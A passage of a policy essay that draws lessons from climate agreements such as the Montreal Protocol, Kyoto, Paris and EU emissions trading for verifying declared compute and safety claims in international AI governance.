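Writers who compare climate and AI governance generally agree that AI governance can learn from climate policy, but they draw different lessons. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats the IPCC as a blueprint for scientific assessment of AI risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts more weight on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It credits the treaty's success to scientific consensus, available substitutes and help for poorer countries. It also warns that AI develops faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition, so AI may need new institutions.

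They also differ over Kyoto and Paris. A Tech Policy Press article on what AI summits can learn from climate conferences blames Kyoto's failure largely on the United States' refusal to ratify it. Barrett (2024) and his co-authors, who write only about climate, think Kyoto got the incentives wrong and prefer narrow, binding agreements linked to trade. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* considers Paris as a possible model and notes that it has more than 190 parties and the support of many scholars.

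Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none sets conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. For AI, he recommends limiting training compute for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when developers could safely exceed the limit.

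Most of these lessons concern how to get countries to join and cooperate, but they can also help with verifying declared figures. An IPCC for AI could develop common testing methods, much as the IPCC wrote guidelines for emissions inventories, but it would not audit individual developers. Trade measures could penalize false reporting enough to make honest reporting worthwhile. Because so few companies make advanced chips, treaty members could threaten to cut off a country's supply, though the threat would be weak against a country that already had enough chips or could make its own.

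### Four lessons and the objections to them

Regulators should measure before they allocate. The EU allocated emissions allowances using unverified figures and discovered the surplus of allowances a year later. For AI, measuring first would mean collecting metered compute and outside test results before granting exemptions. But the EU got its first verified emissions figures only two and a half years after adopting the trading directive, and Finke cites a leading AI data centre that took about four months to build. A similar wait for AI measurements would outlast several generations of models. Regulators could avoid the delay by applying the duties to everyone first and considering exemptions once they had measurements, though this would require some unnecessary work for harmless models.

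They should also use one method for every developer, with the same tests, number of attempts and tools. Otherwise each developer can choose the method that suits it, as governments do when they write their own business-as-usual projections. However, if developers know the common tests, they can all train their next models to do well or badly on them, whereas European companies could not go back and raise their 2005 emissions. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into satisfying whatever condition an agreement sets, regardless of its purpose, and notes that conditions that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. Secret tests that change regularly would help, but they would make it harder for developers to contest results they thought were wrong.

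The law should settle in advance who may overrule a declaration and on what evidence. The Commission spent five years in court over Poland's cap because the directive had left this unclear. Keeping a duty in force during a dispute, as the EU's AI Act does for exemptions, also removes the reward for delay. But the reviewer may know less than the developer, especially if it is an office of 36 people, and a clear power to overrule makes its mistakes binding. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can also expose sensitive information and concentrate power. An appeal with a short deadline might limit the damage, if governments can find experts to hear it who don't depend on the companies.

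Where nobody can check a claim, uniform duties are safer than duties that vary with the claim. Harrison and Lagunoff's result on uniform quotas is consistent with this, but it concerns countries sharing a stock of carbon and doesn't establish anything about AI. For AI, uniform duties would mean requiring the same outside evaluation and security of every developer above a compute threshold, whatever it declares about risk. Developers would then gain nothing by falsely claiming safety, but they would also lose part of the reward for actually making a model safer. A developer that spent heavily on a safer design would have the same duties as a careless rival, and one that trained a dangerous model with compute below the threshold would have none.
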